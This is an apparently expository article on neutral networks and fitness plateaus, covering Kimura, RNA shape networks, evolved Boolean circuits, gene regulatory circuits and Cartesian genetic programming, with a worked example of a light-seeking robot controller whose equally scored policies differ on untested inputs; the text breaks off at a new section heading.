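# Neutral networks in evolved Boolean controllers, and whether equally rewarded policies drift toward unexpected behaviour

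## Plateaus, neutral mutations and Boolean controllers

A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same fitness and are linked by single mutations, so a population can evolve from any one of them to any other with no change in fitness. The idea comes from population genetics and from work on RNA molecules in the 1990s, and researchers who evolve programs and circuits on computers also study it. It is relevant to machine learning because training, like natural selection, works from a score. If many different policies earn the same score, and small changes lead from one to the next, the score alone does not determine which one training produces. A policy's behaviour could even change during a long training run while its score stayed the same. How far this happens, and whether the change in behaviour matters, depends on the system. Small circuits of logic gates are a convenient place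 to begin because a computer can check every variant.

### Mutation, selection and drift

A genotype is the heritable description that mutation changes. In a living thing it is a sequence of DNA or RNA letters, and in an evolved circuit it is a list of gates and the wires between them. The phenotype is what the genotype produces and selection can act on, such as a folded molecule, the function a circuit computes, or an animal's behaviour. Fitness is the rate at which a genotype reproduces. In artificial evolution, the experimenter replaces fitness with a computed score, the measured reward, and copies high scorers more often.

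Mutations are random copying errors that supply new genotypes. Selection is the spread of fitter genotypes at the expense of the rest. Drift is change that accumulates by chance because selection does not oppose it. If a new mutant appears in a population of M individuals and is exactly as fit as the others, it has a 1/M chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, since everyone will eventually descend from just one of the present members. If such mutations arise at a rate u per individual in each generation, the population produces Mu of them per generation, and Mu × 1/M = u of them eventually take over. Neutral mutations therefore take over at the same rate as they arise per individual, regardless of population size.

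### From peaks to plateaus

*A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015) recounts how the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution in 1932. He drew the possible gene combinations as networks in which each line stood for one genetic change, and likened differences in fitness to differences in altitude. The largest network had 32 combinations, each one step away from five others and two steps away from ten. Selection carries a species uphill to the nearest peak, and Wright's problem was how the species could then cross a valley to a higher one.

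Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, calls the landscape metaphor deeply flawed, partly because Wright drew on a flat page something that he himself estimated needed about 9,000 dimensions. With so many directions to move in, there may be a way around a valley, so a population may not need to cross it.

Motoo Kimura's argument for neutral mutations began with the speed of molecular change. Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, averaged the rates for several proteins and got about one substitution every 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. Over a whole mammalian genome, that comes to one substitution in the population roughly every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had earlier estimated one in about 300 generations, because selection replaces a gene variant only through deaths or lost offspring. Since no mammal could sustain such losses every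 two years, Kimura concluded that most of the mutations behind these substitutions were almost neutral, and that biologists had underrated drift. The dispute that followed was about the proportions of selection and drift. Dietrich and Skipper note that both camps accepted that both occur. A landscape with neutral mutations still has hills and valleys, but it also has many plateaus.

Equally fit sequences are not necessarily connected by single mutations. *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (Maynard Smith, 1970) answered the objection that working proteins are too rare among all possible sequences for mutation to find them. It used a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every intermediate must be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Let N be the number of proteins one mutation away from a working protein, and f the fraction of these that work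 at least as well in some environment. If fN is greater than 1, working proteins form a network that evolution can travel. For a protein of 100 amino acids, N is about 1,000, so f has to exceed one in a thousand. This condition applies only to the neighbours of working proteins, and the fraction of working proteins among all sequences can be far lower. *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (Maynard Smith, 1962) had described the alternative, in which fN is below 1 and the landscape is a sea with many small islands. The condition is rough because it counts improvements as well as neutral steps, and some working proteins can be isolated even where most are connected.

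RNA allowed a more exact test, because a program can predict a molecule's shape, meaning the pattern of paired letters into which it folds, from its sequence. In 1994 Schuster, Fontana and colleagues reported in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* that sequences far outnumber shapes, that a few shapes are common and most are rare, and that "extensive neutral networks" of sequences with the same shape run through the space of sequences. *Chance and necessity in evolution*, a later review by Schuster and Fontana (1999), counts the shapes formed by all 1.07 billion thirty-letter sequences that use only G and C. These sequences fold into 218,820 shapes, and roughly the most common tenth of the shapes account for 93.4% of the sequences.

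### Neutral neighbours, degrees and networks

The definitions apply to both molecules and circuits. Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, describe a fitness landscape as a set S of possible genotypes, a rule V that assigns each genotype s a set of neighbours V(s), and a function f that gives each genotype's fitness. The neighbours are usually the genotypes one mutation away.

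- A *neutral neighbour* of s is a genotype s′ in V(s) with f(s′) = f(s). The mutation from s to s′ is then reward-preserving.
- The *neutral degree* of s is the number of its neutral neighbours. Divided by the number of all its neighbours, it gives the mutational robustness of s.
- A *neutral network* is a connected component of the graph that joins every genotype to its neutral neighbours. Any member can reach any other by neutral steps, and no neutral step leads out.

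A *plateau* is the set of all genotypes with a given reward, so one plateau can hold several neutral networks. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. When reward measurements are noisy, "equal" has to mean equal within some tolerance, and the size of a plateau depends partly on that tolerance.

In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen studied an RNA example that illustrates all these quantities. Their sequences have 18 letters and fold into one particular shape with six base pairs. Each sequence has 18 × 3 = 54 neighbours. A G–C pair can turn into G–U and then into A–U by single mutations that leave the pairing intact, but turning it into C–G takes two changes at once. This alone divides the sequences that could form the shape into 2⁶ = 64 groups with no neutral path between them. The one group they enumerated contained two neutral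 networks, of 51,028 and 5,169 sequences. In the larger network, the neutral degree ranged from 1 to 24 with a mean of 12, so an average member kept its shape under 22% of its possible mutations.

### A controller with sixteen rows

A Boolean function takes n on/off inputs and returns one on/off output. A truth table defines it completely by listing the output for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, one per row. Each row can hold either output, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions, which is 65,536 for four inputs and more than four billion for five. Engineers build these functions from logic gates. An AND gate is on when both its inputs are on, an OR gate is on when at least one is, and NAND and NOR gates output the opposite of AND and OR.

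A Boolean controller uses Boolean functions to turn sensor readings into actions. If it has memory, some of its inputs are bits it stored earlier, so the same reading can lead to different actions at different times. Without memory, its truth table is its whole policy, the rule that sets its action in each situation.

A hypothetical robot has four light sensors, facing front, right, back and left, and can either drive forward or stay put. An evaluator tests it once in each of the ten possible arrangements of one or two lamps, with no two lamps in the same direction. Driving earns a point for a lamp in front and loses a point for a lamp behind. Lamps to the side don't affect the score, and staying put scores zero. The other six of the table's sixteen rows are untested inputs: total darkness, the four arrangements with three lamps, and the one with four. The last column of the table gives the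 policy "drive if there is a lamp in front and none behind".

| Front | Right | Back | Left | In the evaluation? | Points for driving | Example policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | – | stay |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | stay |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | −1 | stay |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | −1 | stay |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | stay |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | stay |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | −1 | stay |
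| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | – | stay |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | +1 | drive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | +1 | drive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | stay |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | – | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | +1 | drive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | – | drive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | – | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | – | stay |

The example policy earns the highest possible reward, 3, as does every other policy that drives in the three rows worth +1 and stays in the three worth −1. The remaining ten rows, four in the evaluation and six outside it, can hold either value, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies earn the maximum reward. If the genotype is the last column and a mutation flips one entry, each of these policies has a neutral degree of 10 out of 16. They form a single neutral network because the free rows can change one at a time in any order.

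The next plateau down, at a reward of 2, is split into six separate neutral networks. A policy earns 2 points by getting exactly one of the six rows that matter wrong. There are 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 such policies, and each network contains those that make the same mistake. A policy that changes one entry at a time can only exchange one mistake for another by passing through a reward of 3 or 1. If a mutation could flip two entries at once, all six networks would join into one. Whether a plateau is connected therefore depends on the kind of mutation as well as the plateau, and encoding the same policies differently can change it.

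### Silent, visible and hidden changes

Suppose a mutation flips the entry for total darkness. The robot now drives off in the dark, but its reward is still 3 because the evaluator never tests it without light. This is a hidden change, meaning one that alters only responses to untested inputs. A controller's response to such an input is a latent phenotype, a response on which selection has never acted.

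Flipping the entry for one lamp in front and one behind makes the robot drive in that situation, where it used to stay. The change is visible to anyone watching the evaluation, but the score stays the same because the robot gains one point and loses another.

A silent change is a mutation that alters no response. Silent changes are impossible when the genotype is the column of sixteen entries, because every mutation there changes some response, but they are possible when the genotype is a description in gates. The example policy needs two gates. Gate 1 is a NAND gate with both inputs wired to the back sensor, so it is on exactly when that sensor is off. Gate 2 is an AND gate that takes the front sensor and the output of gate 1, and switches on the motor. Replacing the NAND in gate 1 with a NOR changes the genotype but leaves all sixteen rows of the policy the same, because the two kinds of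 gate behave identically when both inputs carry the same signal.

A mutation in a gate can also change several rows at once. If one input of the original gate 1 is moved from the back sensor to the right sensor, the robot drives when there is a lamp in front unless there are lamps both behind and to the right. This changes the front-and-back row, which comes up in the evaluation and earns no reward, and the front, back and left row, which never comes up. The mutation counts as visible, but it also changes an untested response.

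Schuster and Fontana insist on distinguishing two maps in RNA, one from genotype to phenotype and another from phenotype to fitness. Both are typically many-to-one. The distinction explains why silent changes differ from the rest. Silent changes come from the first map, which in RNA folding does not depend on what selection rewards. Visible and hidden changes come from the second, and they are neutral only under a particular evaluation. If the evaluator adds a trial in the dark and deducts a point for driving, the flipped darkness entry lowers the score by a point, while exchanging NAND for NOR remains neutral under any test.

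### Four questions for any system

Whether equally rewarded policies will drift toward unexpected behaviour comes down to four questions, and the answer to each has to be yes.

1. Is there a large plateau?
2. Is it connected?
3. Does the training process move along it?
4. Does behaviour that people care about vary along it?

The size of a neutral network is, by itself, weak evidence that equally rewarded policies behave differently. Adding a hundred gates with unconnected outputs to the robot's circuit makes the number of genotypes with top marks enormous, but no mutation in those gates changes the robot's behaviour.

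In a large space, it is hard to establish whether a plateau is connected. For proteins, *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes neutral networks as widespread, but notes that a quantitative account of how the whole space connects remains elusive. If a plateau is split into disconnected pieces, training runs from different starting points can land on different pieces and differ permanently. This difference comes from chance in where each run lands, and further training by neutral steps cannot move a policy from one piece to another.

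A neutral path can also exist but rarely be followed. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* treats English four-letter words as a neutral network and compares two routes through it. The route from WORD to GENE lies deep in a well-connected core, and a population evolves along it easily. The route from OPUS to ARTS follows a narrow ridge that a population can hardly cross, although every step is just as neutral. Other training methods differ in whether and how they move when the reward is flat.

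Exactly half of the 1,024 top-scoring robots drive off in the dark. How much this matters depends on where they are used. It has no consequence in a building where the lights are always on, but it is a serious fault in a building with a staircase if the power fails.

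## How large and how connected the plateaus of Boolean circuits are

If a space holds only millions of genotypes, researchers can count the members of each plateau exactly. A computer evaluates every genotype, groups those with the same function or reward, and checks which ones single mutations connect. In larger spaces, researchers estimate from samples. A random sample shows which functions are common but reveals little about connections, because two circuits drawn at random are almost never neighbours. To test for a connection, researchers run a neutral walk, in which they repeatedly mutate a circuit and keep the mutant only if it still does the same thing. If a walk from one circuit reaches another, the two belong to the same neutral network, but a walk can also miss a path that exists.

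### All programs of four instructions

Hu, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness, Evolvability, and Accessibility in Linear Genetic Programming*, studied a system small enough to enumerate in full. Its genotypes are four-instruction programs that take two on/off inputs and return one on/off output. There are 2²⁸ such programs, about 268 million, but only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so the average function has almost 17 million programs. According to Milano and Nolfi's (2016) summary in *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability*, the programs for each function form one connected neutral network, and the 16 networks differ greatly in size, which affects how easily evolution finds each function.

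The size of these networks comes from the encoding, since with four-row truth tables as genotypes each function would have exactly one.

Hu, Payne and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics on multiple scales*, distinguish mutations that preserve the phenotype from those that preserve fitness, which matches Schuster and Fontana's two maps. Suppose the reward is the number of rows, out of four, in which a program agrees with a target function. Six of the 16 functions then score 2. Flipping one row of a truth table cannot turn one of these six into another, just as it could not exchange one of the robot's mistakes for another. But changing one instruction of a program can alter two rows at once and leave the score at 2.

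### Circuits with sixteen gates

*The evolvability of programmable hardware* (Raman and Wagner, 2010) models a type of chip with reprogrammable gates and wiring. Its main example has four inputs, four outputs and 16 gates in four columns. Signals only run forward, so the circuit has no memory. Each gate is an OR, AND, NAND, NOR or XOR gate (XOR is on when exactly one of its inputs is on). The genotype is a list of 52 integers. Each gate has three, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its type, and the last four specify which gates supply the outputs. A mutation changes one integer.

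This encoding allows about 10⁴⁵ circuits. The truth table of a function with four inputs and four outputs has 16 rows of four bits each, so there are 2⁶⁴ such functions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Raman and Wagner drew 20 million circuits at random. The most common function turned up about 1,000 times, and most of the functions they found turned up only once.

They then tried to connect circuits that compute the same function. For every function they tested that had appeared more than once in the sample, neutral walks connected all of its sampled circuits. The walks also connected 100 circuits that shift four bits one place to the right, and 100 that rotate them to the left, although neither function had appeared in the sample. These circuits had 16 gates, and the test took too much computation to run on circuits with 36. The test could also have missed small groups of circuits that are disconnected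 from the rest. If such a group held 3% of a function's circuits, 100 independent draws would miss it about one time in twenty. If it held one circuit in a thousand, they would miss it about nine times in ten.

Raman and Wagner tested how far a network extends by taking 2,000 neutral steps from each of 1,000 circuits with different functions. Almost 80% of the walks reached a circuit that differed from the first in all 52 entries, and the average difference reached was about 98% of the entries. The median difference between two random circuits is 85%. A circuit's function therefore hardly limits how different its wiring can become.

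Robustness, the share of a circuit's possible mutations that preserve its function, varies widely within a network. It is typically more than half, but Raman and Wagner show two nine-gate circuits with robustness of 27% and 75%. Larger circuits tend to be more robust, partly because they contain gates that do not contribute to the output. Raman and Wagner found that some robustness remains when they count only mutations in the contributing gates.

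How much remains depends on the circuit. Milano and Nolfi evolved circuits with room for 256 gates to report whether an even number of their four inputs were on. In the best circuits after 6,000 generations, 95% of single mutations were neutral, meaning they left the score unchanged. Among mutations to gates that contributed to the output, only 9% were neutral. If all mutations to the other gates were neutral, about 14 of the 256 gates were in use. Most of this plateau's size comes from unused gates, like the hundred unconnected gates added to the robot's circuit in the earlier example.

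Different parts of a network border on different functions. Raman and Wagner compared the functions one mutation away from the start of a walk with those one mutation away from a circuit later in the walk. After only six steps, more than two thirds of the functions in the two sets combined appeared in only one set, and after 52 steps more than 80% did. Networks for different functions also come close together. For 5,000 pairs of rare functions, the shortest distances they found had a median of 19% of the 52 entries, or about ten changes. Three changes converted a right-shift circuit into a rotating one.

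All the neutral mutations in this study are silent, because Raman and Wagner kept a mutant only if its truth table stayed the same in all 16 rows. A walk therefore affects only which new behaviours the next mutation could produce. Raman and Wagner did not try other encodings, and they do not know whether their results extend to circuits with thousands or millions of gates.

### A plateau counted by hand

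Behaviour can vary across a plateau when the reward concerns only some situations. Payne and Wagner (2013), in *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits*, enumerated a system of this kind, in which three genes switch one another on and off. Each gene has an eight-row truth table that gives its next state for every combination of the three genes' current states, and all three genes update at once. The genotype is the 3 × 8 = 24 table entries, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits. A mutation flips one entry.

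The circuit has eight states, from 000 to 111. Its genotype is effectively a list of each state's three-bit successor. From any starting state, the circuit moves from successor to successor until it reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing, or enters a repeating cycle. Payne and Wagner define a function as a starting state and the fixed point the circuit reaches from it. In terms of reward, a circuit either meets this requirement or fails it.

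The simplest requirement is that a circuit started in 000 stays there. This fixes three of the 24 entries, those that give the successor of 000, and leaves the other 21 free. The requirement is met by 2²¹ = 2,097,152 circuits, one eighth of the total. They form a single neutral network, for the same reason as the robot's top-scoring policies do. Each circuit has a neutral degree of 21, so its robustness is 21/24, or 87.5%. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* proves an upper limit on the average robustness of a set of genotypes of a given size, and this plateau's average robustness equals that limit.

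Now suppose a circuit started in state A has to settle in a different state B. It may go there directly or pass through other states. The direct route fixes the successors of A and B, six entries in all, and leaves 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. A route with one stop fixes nine entries, and any of the six remaining states can be the stop, which adds 6 × 2¹⁵ = 196,608 circuits. Counting routes with up to six stops gives 672,592 circuits in total. Payne and Wagner (2014) report the same number from their enumeration in *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits*.

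This plateau is also a single network. In any circuit that meets the requirement, the states off the route from A to B don't affect the outcome, so neutral mutations can make all of them lead straight to B. Every state except A then leads to B, so the successor of A can change one bit at a time until it is B. With three genes, it can always do this without becoming A. Every circuit on the plateau therefore has a neutral path to one that goes directly from A to B, and these direct circuits are connected to each other because their other entries are free.

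### Several requirements at once

Each additional requirement shrinks the plateau. In the table below, each requirement in the middle column has the form "stay in A", with a different state for each. Each requirement in the right-hand column has the form "go from A to B", and no state is named twice.

| Number of requirements | Circuits, if all are "stay" | Circuits, if all are "go" |
|---|---|---|
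| 1 | 2,097,152 | 672,592 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 11,384 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 124 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1 |

Requirements to stay never split a plateau, since each one settles three entries and leaves the rest free. Requirements to go can split it, because they leave the route open and the routes compete for the same eight states. Suppose that a circuit has to go from 000 to 110 and from 111 to 100. One circuit that does so follows these two routes:

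- 000 → 011 → 101 → 110, where it stays.
- 111 → 001 → 010 → 100, where it stays.

Every state on the route from 000 has an even number of active genes, and every state on the route from 111 has an odd number. Flipping one bit of a successor switches that number between even and odd, which sends the circuit onto the other route and to the wrong end. All 24 possible mutations therefore break a requirement. Four circuits are isolated in this way, because the two middle states on each route can come in either order. The earlier argument for a single requirement fails here because every state is on one of the two routes, so no state's successor can be changed freely.

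In Payne and Wagner's example of a pair of requirements of this type, 11,380 of the circuits that meet both form one neutral network, and the other four are each isolated. With three requirements, only 16% of the possible sets have a plateau in one piece, and some plateaus break into more than 20. Most split plateaus have only a few pieces, but the pieces can differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

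Splitting also means that whether a circuit can meet all its requirements may depend on the order in which it meets them. A circuit that already meets two requirements may be on a piece from which it cannot reach the third without losing one of the first two, even though it could have met all three in another order. Payne and Wagner found that order can matter in this way for 43% of the sets of three requirements and 94% of the sets of six.

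They considered whether a circuit could jump between pieces by two mutations at once. Among all pairs of circuits on different pieces of the same plateau, at most 1% were two mutations apart, so they concluded that such jumps are usually impossible. This is a harsh test, though, because most members of a large network are far from any given circuit, and a circuit needs only one of them nearby. In the isolated circuit above, changing the successor of 000 from 011 to 110 takes two flips. The resulting circuit still meets both requirements and has many neutral neighbours, because 011 and 101 are now off the routes.

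Isolation of this kind also becomes rarer as circuits grow. About one in 2,800 circuits on the three-gene plateau is isolated in this way. Four genes give 16 states, and the same construction then yields 518,400 isolated circuits on a plateau of more than 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which is fewer than two in a billion. Larger fragments may not become rare as quickly.

### Larger gene networks

*Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* (Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner, 2007) encodes each gene as a list of the genes that activate or repress it, rather than as a truth table. A mutation changes one of these interactions. The network must again go from a given starting state to a given fixed point.

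With five genes and six or seven interactions, 37,338 of about 63 million gene networks meet the requirement. A neutral walk that visited ten million networks found every one of them. For 12 genes, where the researchers had to sample, 99.8% belonged to a single connected piece. The networks that work are tightly clustered, as in Maynard Smith's condition for proteins, so their connectedness is not simply a result of the plateau's size. With six genes, only 0.22% of the networks that met the requirement had no neutral neighbour, whereas at least 98.8% would have had none if the same number had been scattered at random through the space. Networks that work are still rare overall, and with 20 genes fewer than one in 100 million meets the requirement.

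Robustness again varied widely. In a sample of 10,000 networks with 20 genes, the share of neutral mutations ranged from 0.33% to 98%. Ciliberti and colleagues found isolated networks when they allowed only one or two interactions per gene, and they attribute the isolation to that limit. When they imposed two requirements, the plateau was more often disconnected, but one giant piece still dominated as the number of genes grew. The severe splitting that Payne and Wagner found therefore results at least partly from having only eight states.

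Ruz, Timmermann and colleagues (2014), in *Neutral space analysis for a Boolean network model of the fission yeast*, report much more fragmentation in a larger system. They required networks of ten nodes to reproduce a sequence of ten states from the yeast cell cycle. An evolutionary search found 10,000 such networks, of which only 330 belonged to the same connected piece as the original model. The researchers conclude that a network leaves this piece for good after about three mutations. However, they looked for connections only among those 10,000 networks. Two networks joined only by paths through networks outside that collection would appear disconnected, so the true plateau could be much better connected. Neutral walks like those of Raman and Wagner would be a fairer test of connectivity.

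Whether a plateau splits also depends on the encoding. Ruz and colleagues describe each network by the strengths of its interactions and the thresholds at which nodes switch on. If the genotype were instead a full set of truth tables, a prescribed sequence of states could not split the plateau, because it would fix some entries and leave the others free. Encodings of molecules can also produce splits, as in van Nimwegen and colleagues' RNA example. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* describes disconnected pieces in models of protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes.

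A looser reward can produce a plateau that is easy to reach and hard to leave. Szejka and Drossel, in *Evolution of Canalizing Boolean Networks*, evolved networks of 20 to 100 nodes in which a single input can determine a node's output regardless of the other inputs. They let a network run until it reached a fixed point or a cycle, then flipped each node in turn. The reward was the percentage of flips after which the network returned to the same fixed point or cycle. Mutations added, removed or redirected a connection, or changed a node's function, and the researchers accepted any mutation that did not lower the reward.

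Every run reached the maximum of 100% within 40 accepted mutations, then continued for 100,000 neutral steps without getting stuck. Szejka and Drossel describe the maximum as "a far-ranging plateau". The average number of inputs per node varied widely and, within a few thousand steps, no longer depended on its starting value. The frequencies of the mutations, rather than the reward, determined where the networks ended up. When deletions of connections were slightly more likely than additions, at 27.5% of mutations against 22.5%, the average settled at around four inputs per node. At 37.5% against 12.5%, it settled at around 1.5.

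Long walks cannot show that all networks that score 100% are connected, and Szejka and Drossel did not count the networks on the plateau. The plateau is broad partly because a network can score 100% with any fixed point or cycle, as long as it returns there after any single disturbance.

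## How evolving circuits move along a plateau

A search drifts along a plateau if a mutant can replace a parent that has the same score. If the mutant must score higher, the search stays where it is until it finds an improvement.

### Accepting ties

Julian Miller and colleagues developed Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), a method for evolving circuits, around 2000. Its genotypes are lists of integers, much like those of Raman and Wagner's circuits. A gate is active if a chain of wires links it to an output, and most genotypes also contain many inactive gates.

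CGP usually runs a (1+4) scheme, in which one parent produces four mutated copies and the best of the five becomes the next parent. Vasicek states in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs* that ties go to an individual that was not the previous parent. An offspring that matches its parent's fitness therefore replaces it, unless another offspring does better.

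Suppose the light-sensing robot from the first example already earns the maximum reward of 3, and each offspring has one flipped entry in its sixteen-row table. Ten entries are free, so an offspring keeps the top score with probability 10/16. The chance that at least one of four offspring does so is 1 − (6/16)⁴, or 98%, so the policy changes in almost every generation. After ten changes, each free entry has a 45% chance of differing from its original value, close to the 50% expected by chance. A scheme that accepted only improvements would keep the original policy forever, because no policy scores above 3.

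Accepting ties can also help a search that is below the maximum score reach a higher one. Suppose a circuit needs to compute XOR but has only AND, OR and NAND gates. Three gates are enough: an OR and a NAND that take the same two inputs, and an AND that combines their outputs. If the search accepts ties, these pieces can come together in inactive gates over many generations, and one rewiring then connects them to the rest of the circuit. If the search rejects ties, a single offspring has to acquire all the missing pieces at once. Silent changes still build up in such a search, but only when they accompany an improvement. Accepting ties doesn't guarantee a higher score, because selection does not protect a half-built piece and the next mutation may well break it.

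### When a difference is too small to matter

Neutral mutations take over at the rate at which they arise, whatever the population's size, and mutations that are almost neutral behave in nearly the same way. Let a mutant leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the others in a population of M. A formula that Kimura had published by 1962, before the neutral theory, gives its chance of taking over as approximately

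(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ms)).

When the population size M times the mutant's advantage s is close to zero, the mutant's chance of taking over the population is about 1/M, the same as for a neutral mutation. In a population of 100, a mutant with a disadvantage of 0.1% has about 90% of a neutral mutant's chance, and one with an advantage of 0.1% has about 110%. In a population of 10,000, the same advantage makes the chance 20 times a neutral mutant's, and the same disadvantage makes it about 24 million times smaller. A difference is effectively neutral when the size of s is well below 1/M, so small populations drift across differences that large ones do not.

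Mihaljev and Drossel (2008), in *Evolution of a population of random Boolean networks*, varied the strength of selection. They evolved populations of 50 networks with 50 nodes each. The reward was the same as in Szejka and Drossel, the share f of single-node flips after which a network returns to its fixed point or cycle. A network's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to e^(pf), where p sets the strength of selection. The smallest possible difference in f is one flip in 50, or 0.02. At p = 0.5, that difference makes a network 1% more likely to become a parent, and fitness changed much as it did without selection. At p = 1 the advantage is 2%, which equals 1/M, and selection had a clear effect. The match with 1/M is rough, because many mutations changed f by more than one flip.

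The (1+4) scheme compares exact scores, so the smallest difference decides a comparison. Milano and Nolfi made small differences matter less by adding noise to the scores of their parity circuits, in which each of the 16 rows is worth 0.0625. If each score has a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, a circuit with one fewer correct row still wins about 7% of direct comparisons. Across five mutation rates, 62 of 150 runs with this much noise reached a perfect circuit within 6,000 generations, compared with 50 of 150 without noise. Milano and Nolfi conclude that moderate noise helps by keeping the population varied, but the difference could be due to chance.

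### Where a population gathers

An evolving population may spend more time at some members of a neutral network than at others. Van Nimwegen and colleagues worked out where it spends its time, assuming that genotypes off the network are much less fit and that each offspring receives one random mutation with probability μ.

If Mμ is far below 1, new mutants are so rare that the population nearly always consists of copies of one genotype. It behaves like a single lineage in which each mutation leads to a random neighbour. The lineage moves there if the mutation is neutral and otherwise stays put. It rarely reaches a genotype with few neutral neighbours, but takes a long time to leave one. These two effects cancel exactly, so in the long run the lineage spends equal time at every genotype in the network.

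A population with many mutants in every generation concentrates more on genotypes with many neutral neighbours than a single lineage does. Suppose three genotypes form a chain, A–B–C, so that A and C each have one neutral neighbour and B has two. A single lineage spends a third of its time at each genotype, which gives a mean neutral degree of 4/3, or 1.33. In a population large enough for chance to be ignored, let A and C each hold a share a and B hold a share b. B gains mutants from both A and C, in proportion to 2a, while A gains them only from B, in proportion to b. Mutants outside the network leave few descendants, and the offspring of those still on it take their place. The shares stop changing when every genotype gains in proportion to its present share, so 2a/b = b/a and b = √2 × a. B then holds 41% of the population, and the mean neutral degree is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 2 = 1.41.

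The same calculation works for any network with the help of its adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per genotype that has a 1 wherever two genotypes are neutral neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. For the chain, the matrix is

0 1 0
1 0 1
0 1 0

Multiplying this matrix by the list of shares gives what each genotype gains. At equilibrium, the result is the same list multiplied by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, here √2. This eigenvalue equals the population's mean neutral degree and does not depend on the mutation rate or on how unfit the genotypes off the network are.

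| How the search moves on A–B–C | Share at A | Share at B | Share at C | Mean neutral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lineage, one attempt per generation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Large population with many mutants | 29% | 41% | 29% | 1.41 |
| Single lineage that always takes a neutral step | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.50 |

The last row of the table describes a lineage that keeps trying mutations until it finds a neutral neighbour, so it never waits at a poorly connected genotype. CGP's (1+4) scheme falls between the two single lineages in the table because it has four attempts per generation to find a neutral neighbour. If d of a genotype's D possible mutations are neutral and each offspring has one mutation, the time the scheme spends at that genotype is proportional to d / (1 − (1 − d/D)⁴). On van Nimwegen and colleagues' RNA network, where D is 54, the scheme would spend 1.9 times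 as long at a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours as at a sequence with one. The ratio would be 1 for a lineage with one attempt per generation and 24 for a lineage that moves every generation.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on that RNA network, whose mean neutral degree is 12.0 and whose largest eigenvalue is about 15.7. Populations of 10,000 converged to a mean degree of 15.7 whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. Across populations of 20 to 10,000 and three mutation rates, the mean degree depended only on Mμ, the product of population size and mutation rate. It was close to 12.0 when Mμ was below 1, rose with Mμ, and levelled off at about 15.7 when Mμ reached roughly 500. Large populations were therefore 31% more robust than evenly spread ones, but 71% of mutations still destroyed the shape, compared with 78% under an even spread.

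Near-neutrality explains why Mμ matters. A robust genotype does not itself reproduce more, but more of its offspring keep the shape. If one genotype tolerates a fraction r₁ of its mutations and another a fraction r₂, the fractions of their offspring that survive differ by only μ(r₁ − r₂). By the 1/M rule, selection hardly acts on this difference unless Mμ(r₁ − r₂) is around 1 or more.

*Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) proves that the equilibrium population is always more robust than the network's average, provided that mutations are as likely in one direction as in the other, genotypes off the network have zero fitness, and members of the network differ in robustness. The robot's 1,024 top-scoring policies do not meet the last condition because they all have a neutral degree of 10, so even a large population spreads evenly over them.

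How much extra robustness evolves depends on how unequal the degrees are. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* considers networks in which each possible link between genotypes is present at random. If the probability of a link stays fixed as genotypes get longer, the degrees become nearly equal and little extra robustness evolves. If the probability falls so that the mean degree stays constant, the effect is large. Researchers can also use the theory to infer properties of a network from the population on it. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) does this for evolving proteins. It estimates that the network's largest eigenvalue is 51% of the number of possible single-letter changes to the gene, which is higher than the network's average connectivity.

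This pull toward robustness can favour small circuits. A mutation to an inactive gate is harmless, so a circuit with fewer active gates passes on its function more reliably. Milano and Nolfi let 30 populations of 20 evolved parity circuits drift for 100,000 generations, discarding every mutant that computed a different function. When an offspring could replace any parent, the active part of most circuits shrank. When it could replace only its own parent, so that the 20 lineages never competed, the active part tended to grow. The two conditions had the same plateau and rule for ties, and differed only in whether lineages competed.

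Small circuits are also harder to improve. Milano and Nolfi found a correlation of 0.90 between a circuit's active size and the number of new functions that could be reached by mutating the circuit and its neutral variants. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) report that schemes with a single parent, such as (1+4), largely outperform schemes that keep several parents in competition, and they attribute this to competition favouring simple circuits. Milano and Nolfi's earlier study also suggests that making gates fail at random during evaluation can counter this bias. Circuits that evolved with such faults were larger and could reach about 915 new functions on average, compared with 583 for circuits that evolved without faults. However, the faults also change what the reward measures, since a circuit's score then depends partly on how it performs when gates fail.

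### Different mutation rates, different regions

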